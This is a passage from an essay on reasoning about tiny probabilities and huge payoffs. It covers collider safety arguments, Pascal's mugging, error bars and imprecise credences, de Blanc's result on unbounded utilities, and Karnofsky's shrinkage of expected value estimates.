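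These figures are evidence about P(not A), but many of the errors behind them would not change a risk estimate much. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) criticized other physicists' handling of tiny probabilities. In 2015 he added a note admitting that he had misstated one of their bounds by a factor of two, which, as he pointed out, made no difference to his argument. An agent that counts every such slip as a flaw will get a high P(not A), but it must then use a low P(X|not A), because most slips leave the risk roughly unchanged. One could check a one in a thousand rate of serious flaws by re-examining several thousand papers, but there is no such record of how often disasters follow when a safety argument fails.

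Sometimes a probability has no calculation behind it. Kent describes a published interview in which the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have halted the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The wartime analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contains no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large.

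### The collider reports

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to collide gold nuclei at record energies in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that the collisions would create strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might absorb one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

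The usual argument that heavy-ion colliders are safe was that cosmic rays have struck the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet from a cosmic-ray impact would travel at nearly the speed of light and almost certainly break up, whereas a collider might produce one slow enough to survive.

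They therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, which can also produce slow strangelets. They estimated how often such collisions happen, how many strangelets would end up in newly forming stars, and how many stars would explode as a result. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, they concluded that the chance of a dangerous strangelet is below about 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, this gives a risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

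Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. That doubt would add less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ to the risk only if P(X|not A) were below about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

It could be that low. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the laboratory's safety review, also gave theoretical reasons to think that small strangelets would not be stable and that the collider would be a poor way to make them. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent found possible flaws in the astronomical bounds but said these flaws did not affect the theoretical arguments. However, nobody had turned those arguments into a probability.

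Dar and colleagues also misinterpreted their result when they wrote that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. At their bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about one disaster would be expected in that time, so, as Kent points out, the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point. Over the collider's planned ten years, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which allows up to 120 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion.

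Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) reported a flaw in the reasoning from survival in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. To avoid this bias, they used the time at which the Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen at most once per billion years. They then assumed that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, which put the accelerator risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

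Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained a "fundamental error". If disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, a planet that forms late is as likely as one that forms early to last long enough to produce observers, so the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about the rate. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They rely on the Earth's late formation only for vacuum decay, in which space would collapse into a lower-energy state. For the other disasters, they use surviving planets and old stars as evidence.

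Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. Under the most cautious assumptions in the safety review, the factor is only 10. Those assumptions are unlikely, but justifying a bound of 10⁻¹² would require showing that their probability is small compared with 10⁻¹², and nobody had done so.

Ord and colleagues present the selection effect as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that survival records are biased in this way. If he is right, the original reasoning was sound on this point and the correction was wrong. Either way, experts published a mistaken argument about a question on which they claimed accuracy to many orders of magnitude.

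The debate turned to black holes when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave three arguments that the collider was safe. Several physical theories imply that any black hole it made would evaporate at once. If a black hole didn't evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made similar charged black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

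Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. If three arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if there is also a one in a thousand chance of a misunderstanding that would defeat all three, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a thousand. The arguments need to rest on different theories and data, preferably with different people checking them.

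They also calculate how low the LHC's risk from a flawed safety argument has to be. To keep expected deaths below 1,000 with 6.5 billion people alive, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if P(not A) is as low as one in 10,000, P(X|not A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They consider it overly bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be treated as final.

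This does not show that the collider was dangerous. Even if the safety argument were flawed, a black hole could form only if gravity became strong at the energies the collider reaches. Giddings and Mangano list several other conditions for a black hole to be dangerous. A physicist could reasonably use these conditions to argue for a P(X|not A) well below 0.15 per cent.

Mangano later gave a figure in a talk that would be much harder to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that he spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, although physicists had published no odds. If the argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the overall probability can be 10⁻⁴⁰ only if P(X|not A) is no more than 10⁻³⁶.

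### Tiny probabilities that survive the doubt

It can be right to assign a probability below one in a million, even if every argument has at least that chance of being wrong. Ord and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that nobody could run a lottery without being able to predict probabilities that low.

Suppose Bob holds one of 100 million tickets in a lottery with one winner, so his chance of winning is 10⁻⁸. He may suspect that the draw is rigged, but Alexander points out that this should not raise his estimate unless he has reason to think it is rigged in his favour. The chances of all the tickets must add up to 1, so a flaw that helps one ticket must hurt others. Without information about which tickets it helps, P(X|not A) is also 10⁻⁸, and the formula gives 10⁻⁸ however large P(not A) is.

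A safety report lacks this protection because the probabilities of different disasters do not have to add up to a fixed total. An error in the argument that one disaster is improbable does not make another less likely.

A probability can be far smaller than Bob's and still be easy to overturn. Suppose someone promises to draw a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰. Even a listener who distrusts the generator must give at least one number a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or less. The person then announces one such number. They misread the result 1 per cent of the time, with every wrong number equally likely. The probability of drawing this number and reading it correctly is 0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the probability of drawing another number and misreading it as this one is about 0.01 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. After one announcement, the listener should be 99 per cent sure that this number was drawn.

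Someone can therefore hold a very low credence and still be ready to change their mind. The announcement is convincing because a mistaken speaker would be extremely unlikely to name that particular number. But the mugger's claim to have magical powers gives Pascal almost no reason to raise his credence, because a liar who wants the wallet would make that claim just as readily as someone who has the powers.

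### The same doubt about a gain

The formula works the same way if X is something good. Suppose an agent's model gives an action a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a payoff worth 10¹⁵ units. The expected value is 10⁻⁵ units, so an agent that trusts the model would not spend even 1 unit of effort on it. Now suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is wrong, in which case the action has a one in a million chance of succeeding. The allowance for error is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, and the expected value becomes 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ units. A one in a thousand doubt about the model has raised the expected value by eleven orders of magnitude.

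Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong is a reason for caution about colliders, but it makes Pascal easier to rob. If he gave the mugger's promise the same probability of 10⁻⁹, an offer of 10¹⁸ happy days would have an expected value of a billion days instead of 100.

Even for colliders, both the benefits and the risks are uncertain. Kent notes that an experiment may lead to an unforeseen discovery that saves many lives, and that the probability of this is not necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He says this might offset the risk, but that there may be unforeseen harms too.

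The agent could refuse to grant the allowance. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticizes people who assign nontrivial probabilities to implausible claims without new evidence, and argues that such probabilities need extensive support. That criticism applies to the 10⁻⁹ here, because the agent guessed both of its factors. The agent also can't give every claim a minimum probability of 10⁻⁹, because more than a billion mutually exclusive claims would then have probabilities that sum to more than 1. A minimum that ignores the size of the promise would also repeat Pascal's mistake of fixing his credence before he heard the offer.

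But refusing to guess still leaves the agent without a value for the allowance. If the action costs 1, it is worth taking whenever the allowance is above 10⁻¹⁵, a millionth of the original guess. To bring the allowance down that far with P(X|not A) still at one in a million, the agent would need to reduce P(not A) to 10⁻⁹. That would take three independent arguments, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing, and for most speculative payoffs the agent would be lucky to have one.

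Doubting the formula also doesn't help much. Ord and colleagues consider a reader who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and that one should take reported figures at face value. If the reported probability is 10⁻⁹ and their method revises it to 10⁻⁶, this reader's overall probability is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. That is a tenth of the revised figure but still a hundred times the reported one.

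### The dropped pencil

The argument still permits everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can completely rule out that they would cause disaster. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The expected losses from the two choices therefore balance, and the agent can decide on ordinary grounds.

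*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends taking precautions against even improbable catastrophes, considers the same objection, which it calls Pascal's mugging. One of its replies is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't help an agent whose probabilities really are tiny, though it may be a good reason to set the objection aside in the debate about AI disasters.

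The chances no longer balance once there is a reason to expect the outcome from one choice more than from the other. Running a collider concentrates energy in a way that physicists can connect to a possible disaster, and leaving it off does not. The mugger's promise to deliver if Pascal pays is itself such a reason. Pascal can reply that other muggers might reward him for refusing, but he would then have to show that their offers balance this one.

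As with the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger, a rough balance between the probabilities is not enough to justify refusing. Suppose Pascal gives a 10⁻⁹ chance to receiving 10¹⁸ happy days if he pays, and a chance 1 per cent smaller if he refuses. The difference is only 10⁻¹¹, but multiplied by 10¹⁸ happy days it comes to 10 million, while his wallet is worth one happy day. Keeping the wallet would be justified only if the two probabilities agreed to within one part in a billion.

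## How to state the uncertainty in a tiny probability and a huge payoff

Pascal can't estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within one part in a billion, so he should say how far off his estimate may be. The table shows several ways to do this for Bostrom's original offer, in which Pascal gives up a wallet worth one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ happy days.

| Format | What Pascal states | Expected value in happy days |
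|---|---|---|
| Single number | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 |
| Interval in percentage points | 10⁻¹⁶, give or take 1 percentage point | 0 to 10¹⁶ |
| Interval in orders of magnitude | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² | 0.01 to 1 million |
| Full distribution | A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude | about 4 million |
| Set of probabilities | Every probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², with no weights | 0.01 to 1 million, with no average |

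The 4 million figure is correct, because the average of a bell curve like this one can lie far above its middle. It looks like a mistake because about 95 per cent of the curve lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹², and even the top of that range makes the offer worth only 1 million days.

### Percentage points and orders of magnitude

One survey asked people to choose between saving 1,000 years of healthy life for certain and a 1.5 per cent chance of saving 100,000. The long shot has the higher expected value, at 1,500 years. In an online debate, one participant objected that most real-world probabilities might be off by a percentage point. The long shot's expected value could then be anywhere from 500 to 2,500 years, while the safe option's would fall by only 10 years if its chance of success were 99 per cent.

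Others replied that errors equally likely in either direction leave the average at 1.5 per cent, and that people rely on much smaller probabilities all the time. One critic put the chance of being struck by lightning that day at about 0.001 per cent. The original participant answered that this figure could be a few orders of magnitude too high. Someone who would pay $25 to avoid a one in a million chance of death, and assumed every strike is fatal, would spend $250 on lightning protection that day. If the right probability is a thousand times lower, they should spend 25 cents.

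The critic was right that people can know some probabilities to within much less than a percentage point, but percentage points are the wrong unit for errors in probabilities very close to zero. The lightning figure was off by less than 0.001 percentage points, and that still made the recommended spending a thousand times too high.

Error bars in percentage points work even less well for the mugger. Taken literally, "10⁻¹⁶, give or take 1 percentage point" includes negative probabilities. If Pascal discards those and spreads his credence evenly from 0 to 1 per cent, his average becomes half a per cent. That is 5 × 10¹³ times his original estimate, and it depends almost entirely on the width of the error bar.

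An error bar in orders of magnitude keeps a probability above zero but can take it past 1. If an estimate of 50 per cent may be too low by a factor of three, its error bar extends to 150 per cent. Stating the error bar in log odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In base 10, a shift of 1 in either direction takes 50 per cent to about 9 or 91 per cent, and takes 10⁻¹⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻¹⁵.

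### How error bars raise the average

Suppose Pascal thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻¹⁸. These are two orders of magnitude above and below 10⁻¹⁶, but their average is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is fifty times 10⁻¹⁶. The average is higher because an error upwards by a factor of 100 adds far more to it than an error downwards by the same factor takes away.

For a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the increase has an exact formula. Let log₁₀ p follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, so that the median of p is 10ᵐ. Then p = 10^(m + sZ), where Z is a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With t = s × ln 10, or about 2.303s, this becomes

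mean of p = 10ᵐ × mean of e^(tZ)

To find the mean of e^(tZ), multiply e^(tz) by the height of the bell curve, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2), and add up the results over all values of z. The combined exponent can be rearranged:

tz − z²/2 = t²/2 − (z − t)²/2

The last term describes the same bell curve moved t units to the right, which still has a total area of 1. The mean of e^(tZ) is therefore e^(t²/2), and in powers of ten

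mean = median × 10^(1.151 s²)

The multiplier is about 14 for s = 1 and about 40,000 for s = 2. Pascal's distribution has a median of 10⁻¹⁶ and s = 2, so its mean is about 4 × 10⁻¹², which makes the offer worth 4 million days.

Error bars matter much less for effort. If an agent knows a cost to within a factor of 2, s is about 0.3 and the mean is only 27 per cent above the median. An agent that ignores these error bars will usually be slightly too optimistic, but the correction can be larger where extreme overruns are more common than under a bell curve, as in large software projects.

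The derivation also shows which part of the distribution produces the mean. For s = 2, the bell curve moves 4.6 standard deviations to the right, so half of the mean comes from probabilities above about 10⁻⁶·⁸. Pascal gives only a two in a million chance that the right probability is that high. If he cuts his distribution off at 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹², discarding only the outer 5 per cent, the mean drops to about 190 times the median and the offer is worth about 19,000 days instead of 4 million. He could hardly have evidence for one of these distributions over the other, since they differ only in cases he considers very unlikely.

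An agent also has to state whether its best estimate is a mean or a median. If 10⁻¹⁶ is Pascal's mean, error bars with s = 2 imply a median of about 2.5 × 10⁻²¹, and the offer is still worth 100 days. If 10⁻¹⁶ is his median, widening his error bars raises the value of the offer, which makes him easier to rob even if he means to be modest about his knowledge.

The formula stops working when the upper tail reaches a probability of 1. With a median of 10⁻¹⁶ and s = 4, it gives a mean of about 263, which can't be a probability. If Pascal caps every value at 1, the mean is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. A quick check is whether m + 2.303s², the exponent around which the contributions to the mean are centred, is well below zero. With s = 2, it is −6.8 for Pascal but +3.2 for a median of one in a million, where the formula gives a mean of 4 per cent and capping gives about 0.35 per cent. Applying the bell curve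 to log odds instead keeps every value below 1, but the agent then has to calculate the mean numerically.

### What the rest of the distribution is for

If the payoff is fixed, an agent that maximizes expected value in a one-off choice needs only the mean of its distribution over the probability p. A payoff V at probability p is worth p × V, so averaging over p gives V times the mean of p, whatever the distribution's shape. The rest of the distribution matters if the agent can learn something before it chooses or will face similar choices later.

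Suppose again that Pascal thinks there is a one in ten chance that the right probability is 10⁻¹⁶ and a nine in ten chance that it is 10⁻¹⁹. The offer is worth about 10 days on average, so he should hand over his wallet. But if he could first find out which probability is right, he would keep his wallet nine times out of ten. Each time he would save 0.9 days, because the wallet is worth one day and the offer would be worth only 0.1. The information is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 days to him. If he were certain that the probability was 10⁻¹⁷, the information would be worth nothing to him because it wouldn't change his choice.

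The spread also determines how an agent should respond to evidence. Two agents might both give a machine a one in a thousand chance of failing on its next use. One is certain that this is the failure rate. The other thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine is defective and fails one time in ten, and a 99 per cent chance that it never fails. After one failure, the first agent's estimate is still one in a thousand, while the second agent's is one in ten. After 50 uses without a failure, the second agent's estimate is about one in 190,000. If an agent reports only "one in a thousand", readers can't predict how its estimate will change.

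### When the probability depends on the payoff

If the payoff is uncertain too, the agent needs the mean of the product, which can differ from the product of the means. Suppose the logarithms of the probability and the payoff both follow bell curves, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation r. The logarithm of their product then has a variance of s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂, and the earlier formula gives

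mean of product = product of medians × 10^(1.151(s₁² + s₂² + 2r s₁s₂))

The table uses s = 2 for both, with medians of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, whose product is 100 days.

| Correlation | Rise over the product of medians | Expected value in happy days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 orders of magnitude | 1.6 × 10¹¹ |
| −0.5 | 4.6 orders of magnitude | 4 million |
| −0.9 | 0.9 orders of magnitude | about 830 |
| −1 | none | 100 |

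A negative correlation means that if Pascal learned the payoff was larger than he thought, he would lower his probability of receiving it. He reasoned this way when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. If he multiplies the average of his probability estimate by the average of his payoff estimate, he gets 1.6 × 10¹¹ days whatever the correlation. With a correlation of −1, that is too high by a factor of more than a billion, so the correlation may matter more than anything he could learn about either quantity alone.

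A perfect negative correlation removes the whole rise in the mean only if the two spreads are equal, so that a payoff ten times larger is always ten times less likely. If the payoff has s = 3 and the probability has s = 2, the mean is still 14 times the product of the medians. The offer from Yudkowsky's stranger does not come close to meeting the equal-spread condition, because each extra arrow raises the payoff by far more than it lowers the probability.

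### Sets of probabilities instead of one

To use a distribution, Pascal has to choose a median, a standard deviation and a shape for the tail. Nothing he knows about muggers determines these choices, so he could decline to make them and instead hold a set of probabilities without ranking them by credibility.

Many philosophers think thin evidence calls for a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, sets out their case before arguing against it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It is hard to see why the probability that the next object is toothpaste should be 54 per cent or any other exact figure, and more computing power would not help, because the evidence is too unspecific. Defenders of imprecise credences therefore allow a range, such as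 10 to 80 per cent. Lack of evidence alone doesn't create the problem, since, as Elga notes, someone who knows almost nothing about the number of people born in 1984 should still be close to 50 per cent confident that it was even.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Imprecise Probabilities*, the standard way to update a set of probability functions is to update each one separately. The entry also notes that the interval from the lowest to the highest probability leaves out information. For example, Pascal's probability of a reward might range from about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² whether he pays or refuses. The two intervals would look the same even if every function in the set made the reward slightly likelier when he pays.

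Evidence can move such a range without narrowing it. Suppose Pascal sees something that is 1,000 times as likely if the mugger has magical powers as if he doesn't, and this ratio is the same for every member of the set. His range of 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² becomes 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻⁹, which is still eight orders of magnitude wide. A set containing every probability strictly between 0 and 1 would not change at all, because it would already cover the whole log-odds scale. This is an example of belief inertia. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise credences avoids this problem.

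Elga's objection concerns what an agent with imprecise credences should do. He imagines an agent that cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and knows it is about to receive two offers in a row on whether it will rain:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5, so it is foolish to turn down both. An agent with a single probability of rain never turns down both, since Bet A is favourable below 60 per cent and Bet B is favourable above 40 per cent. But if the agent's range is 10 to 80 per cent, each bet is favourable at some probabilities in the range and unfavourable at others. A rule that permits any choice that is best at some probability in the range lets the agent reject Bet A, then Bet B, and miss the certain $5.

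The same thing can happen with tiny probabilities. Suppose a ticket pays 10¹⁶ euros if some very unlikely event occurs, and an agent's probabilities for the event range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹². The ticket's expected value is then between a hundredth of a cent and 10,000 euros. So if one dealer offers to sell the agent a ticket for 1 euro, and another offers to buy the same ticket for 1.50 euros, the permissive rule allows the agent to turn both down.

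One repair Elga considers is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its range. If the range is 10 to 80 per cent, the agent would then value a ticket that pays $100 at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as a precise credence. For very small probabilities, the midpoint also depends on the scale. Halfway between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹² is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ on the ordinary scale, which makes the mugger's offer worth 500,000 days, and 10⁻¹⁶ on the logarithmic scale, which makes it worth 100 days.

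The agent could instead narrow its range to fit each choice it makes. Elga replies that putting on a rain poncho would then make it more confident of rain, although its choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or the agent could plan its choices together and treat rejecting both bets as irrational. Elga objects that once the agent has rejected Bet A, Bet B pays the same as it would have if nobody had offered Bet A. If the agent cares only about money, he argues, its earlier choice can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B. Some philosophers disagree, because agents that keep to their plans end up better off.

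Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have precise credences. Some of his opponents simply accept that an agent may reject both bets, including Isaac Levi, who thinks it would be too rigid to require both choices to fit the same probability. Others defend a rule that avoids the problem. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, support choosing the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. With a range of 10 to 80 per cent, this rule rejects either bet if it comes alone. But an agent that knows both are coming can work backwards:

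1. If it has taken Bet A, taking Bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves a lowest expected value of −$5. It will take Bet B.
2. If it has refused Bet A, taking Bet B has a lowest expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it gives zero. It will refuse Bet B.
3. When it decides on Bet A, it is therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so it takes both bets.

Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that his argument fails against this rule, but adds the drawback that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that his assumptions are too strong and that agents with imprecise credences can choose reasonably.

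Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that such agents can use the backward reasoning, because it requires them to predict their own later choices. She compares them to someone who glimpses a large jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. That person may answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently with the same evidence. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of imprecise credences. A program written to apply the rule of Sahlin and Weirich could predict its own choices, but on her view there would be little reason to call its credences imprecise, because it would bet stably.

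Neither position does much to protect Pascal. Elga's conclusion would require him to have a precise credence but doesn't specify which one. Credences of 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁹ are equally precise, and they lead to opposite choices.

A set that runs from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹² lets Pascal refuse the original offer, which is worth only a hundredth of a day at the low end. But if the mugger raises the offer to 10²¹ days, it is worth at least 10 days at every probability in the set, and Pascal has to pay under any of these rules. Hájek and Jackson make a similar point about the original Wager in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Its audience is finite, so the positive probabilities its members give to God's existence have a minimum, and a large enough finite reward would persuade everyone who gives a positive probability. Pascal could refuse every offer only if the lower end of his set fell as the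 promise grew, or if the set extended all the way to zero.

### Zero, infinitesimal and undefined probabilities

If a finite payoff has a probability of exactly zero, its expected value is zero, even if the payoff is 3↑↑↑↑3 lives. The usual objection to assigning zero is that a rational agent should do so only for impossibilities, a requirement known as regularity. Hájek and Jackson compare God's existence to an unproved mathematical conjecture, which is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Human reasoning is limited, so nobody should be completely certain either way.

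But regularity can't hold everywhere. The time at which a radium atom decays has a continuous distribution, so standard probability theory gives zero probability to its decaying at exactly noon, although it could. Hájek and Jackson conclude that someone can give a claim zero probability without being certain that it is false, though doing so may still be dogmatic. In practice, a probability of zero prevents learning, because an agent that updates by multiplying its odds by the strength of the evidence can never move away from zero, even if the mugger performs miracles in front of it.

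An infinitesimal probability is positive but smaller than every positive real number. It satisfies regularity because it is above zero. Like a probability of zero, it protects Pascal against any finite offer, since an infinitesimal multiplied by a finite number is still infinitesimal, and so worth less than his wallet. If the payoff is infinite, the result depends on which infinitesimal and which infinity the agent uses, and the two might cancel exactly.

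But an infinitesimal probability is almost as hard to revise as zero. In the earlier example, a single announcement could raise a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 99 per cent, but multiplying an infinitesimal by evidence of any finite strength gives another infinitesimal. To assign one, Pascal would have to be sure in advance that no ordinary experience could make the mugger's story even slightly plausible.

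An agent could also decline to assign any probability. Hájek and Jackson discuss this response for people who think there is no evidence either way about God, so that even an imprecise probability would overstate what they know. The expected value is then undefined, so it is neither larger nor smaller than the value of a wallet. The rule no longer requires Pascal to pay, but it doesn't require him to refuse either.

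The missing probability would also affect Pascal's other decisions. Hájek and Jackson point out that any stranger might have the mugger's powers and reward someone who gave them a wallet. If Pascal has no probability for that possibility, he has no expected value for giving money to a beggar or paying a shopkeeper.

### When the payoff has no average

A distribution over probabilities always has a mean, because every probability lies between 0 and 1. Payoffs have no such limit, so their average may not exist even when the agent knows every probability exactly.

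In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if this happens on toss n. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Hájek and Jackson note that most people wouldn't pay more than $20 to play. An agent that stops calculating after 30 tosses estimates the expected value at $30 and omits outcomes with a total probability of about 10⁻⁹. If it continues to 60 tosses, the omitted probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁸, but the estimate doubles to $60 and the omitted value is still infinite.

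If the player wins when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even, the sum becomes 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 and so on. The agent calculates a value of $1 if it stops after an odd number of terms and zero if it stops after an even number, so whether the game looks worth 50 cents depends only on where the agent stops.

De Blanc's theorem, described earlier, shows that an agent with unbounded computable utilities faces this problem in every choice if it takes all computable hypotheses seriously. In his proof, the agent tries something on its environment for the first time, which he represents as giving the environment a new input. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n computer programs produces from that input, ignoring programs that never finish. No computable function can stay above B. If a computable function F did, one could write a program that finds its own position p in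 the list and outputs F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), a contradiction.

For each program that finishes, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has observed and predicts an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the program's output. The hypothesis's credence has a computable lower bound, so its reciprocal stays below some computable function. B rises above that function infinitely often, so infinitely many terms in the expected-value sum have an absolute value of at least 1. A computable utility function therefore gives convergent expected values only if it is bounded.

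Collecting more evidence does not help. In the later version of the proof, which covers repeated interaction, each of the troublesome hypotheses predicts the agent's observations with certainty, so the observations can only raise that hypothesis's probability. De Blanc also shows that if only gains are unbounded, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If losses are unbounded too, it is undefined for every policy, so the agent cannot use it to compare them.

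Apart from bounding utility, de Blanc suggests considering fewer hypotheses. The agent would then have to assign zero probability to some environments that it can describe and that fit its evidence, with the problems that a zero probability causes. He also suggests an uncomputable utility function. If the value of an experience equals the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but expected utility is finite, because value grows linearly with program length while probability shrinks exponentially. But the agent could not calculate that utility exactly. De Blanc also notes that his proof covers only agents that value their own perceptions. It might not apply to an agent that cared about the world beyond them, though he thinks it may be possible to extend the argument to some of those agents.

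In practice, any agent has to stop calculating at some point. Suppose it has covered hypotheses with a total probability of 1 − 10⁻⁹. If every payoff lies between −10⁶ and 10⁶ units, the remaining hypotheses can change the expected value by at most a thousandth of a unit. Without a limit on payoffs, one neglected hypothesis with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a payoff of 2²⁰⁰ would add about 10³⁰ units, and the next might subtract more. In that case the agent can still state exactly how much probability it has ignored, but it can't put error bars on the expected value, because the sum has no correct value to estimate.

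## Correcting a large estimate towards what was already known

An agent usually knows something about an action before anyone estimates its value, even if it is only how much similar actions have achieved. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards that prior, and wider error bars move it further. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors who rank charities by expected value often skip this step. He had in mind donors who admit that an estimate is very rough but use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high.

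One of Karnofsky's examples is the choice between a restaurant with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A diner who takes the averages at face value picks the first, although three reviews are very little evidence. The website BeerAdvocate avoids this mistake by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the restaurant with 3 reviews a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97, and the other 4.70. Karnofsky notes that the site gives no formal reason for choosing ten. He believes it used to add more, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

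### The formula for a normal prior

For estimates that come with error bars instead of a number of reviews, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out the correction. Suppose the true values of actions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate x equals the true value v plus an error, which follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of e. By Bayes' rule, the credence in each v is proportional to the height of the prior at v times the height of the error curve at x − v. Both heights are exponentials, so their exponents add:

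−v²/2 − (x − v)²/(2e²) = −½(1 + 1/e²) × (v − x/(1 + e²))² + a term without v

This is another bell curve, centred on x/(1 + e²), which is the corrected estimate. An estimate of 10 becomes 5 if e = 1, and about 0.1 if e = 10.

The estimate is unbiased in both cases, so if the true value is 3, repeated estimates average 3. But the agent has to infer the true value from the estimate, and most actions with an estimate of 10 have a true value well below 10. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, compares this to an IQ test. Someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on the next, because the population average is 100 and some of the 150 is likely to be luck.

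Karnofsky then applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. He assumed that the error in a claim of size x has a standard deviation of x. The corrected value is x/(1 + x²), which peaks at 0.5 when x = 1. A claim of 10 is corrected to about 0.1, and a claim of a million to about a millionth. On this model, a threat to harm one person should count for more than a threat to harm 100, and the threat from Yudkowsky's stranger should count for almost nothing.

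Larger claims lose value because the evidence for them is weak. If the error is as large as the claim, an estimate of x is only 1.65 times as likely when the true value is x as when it is zero. But under the prior, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than one near zero.

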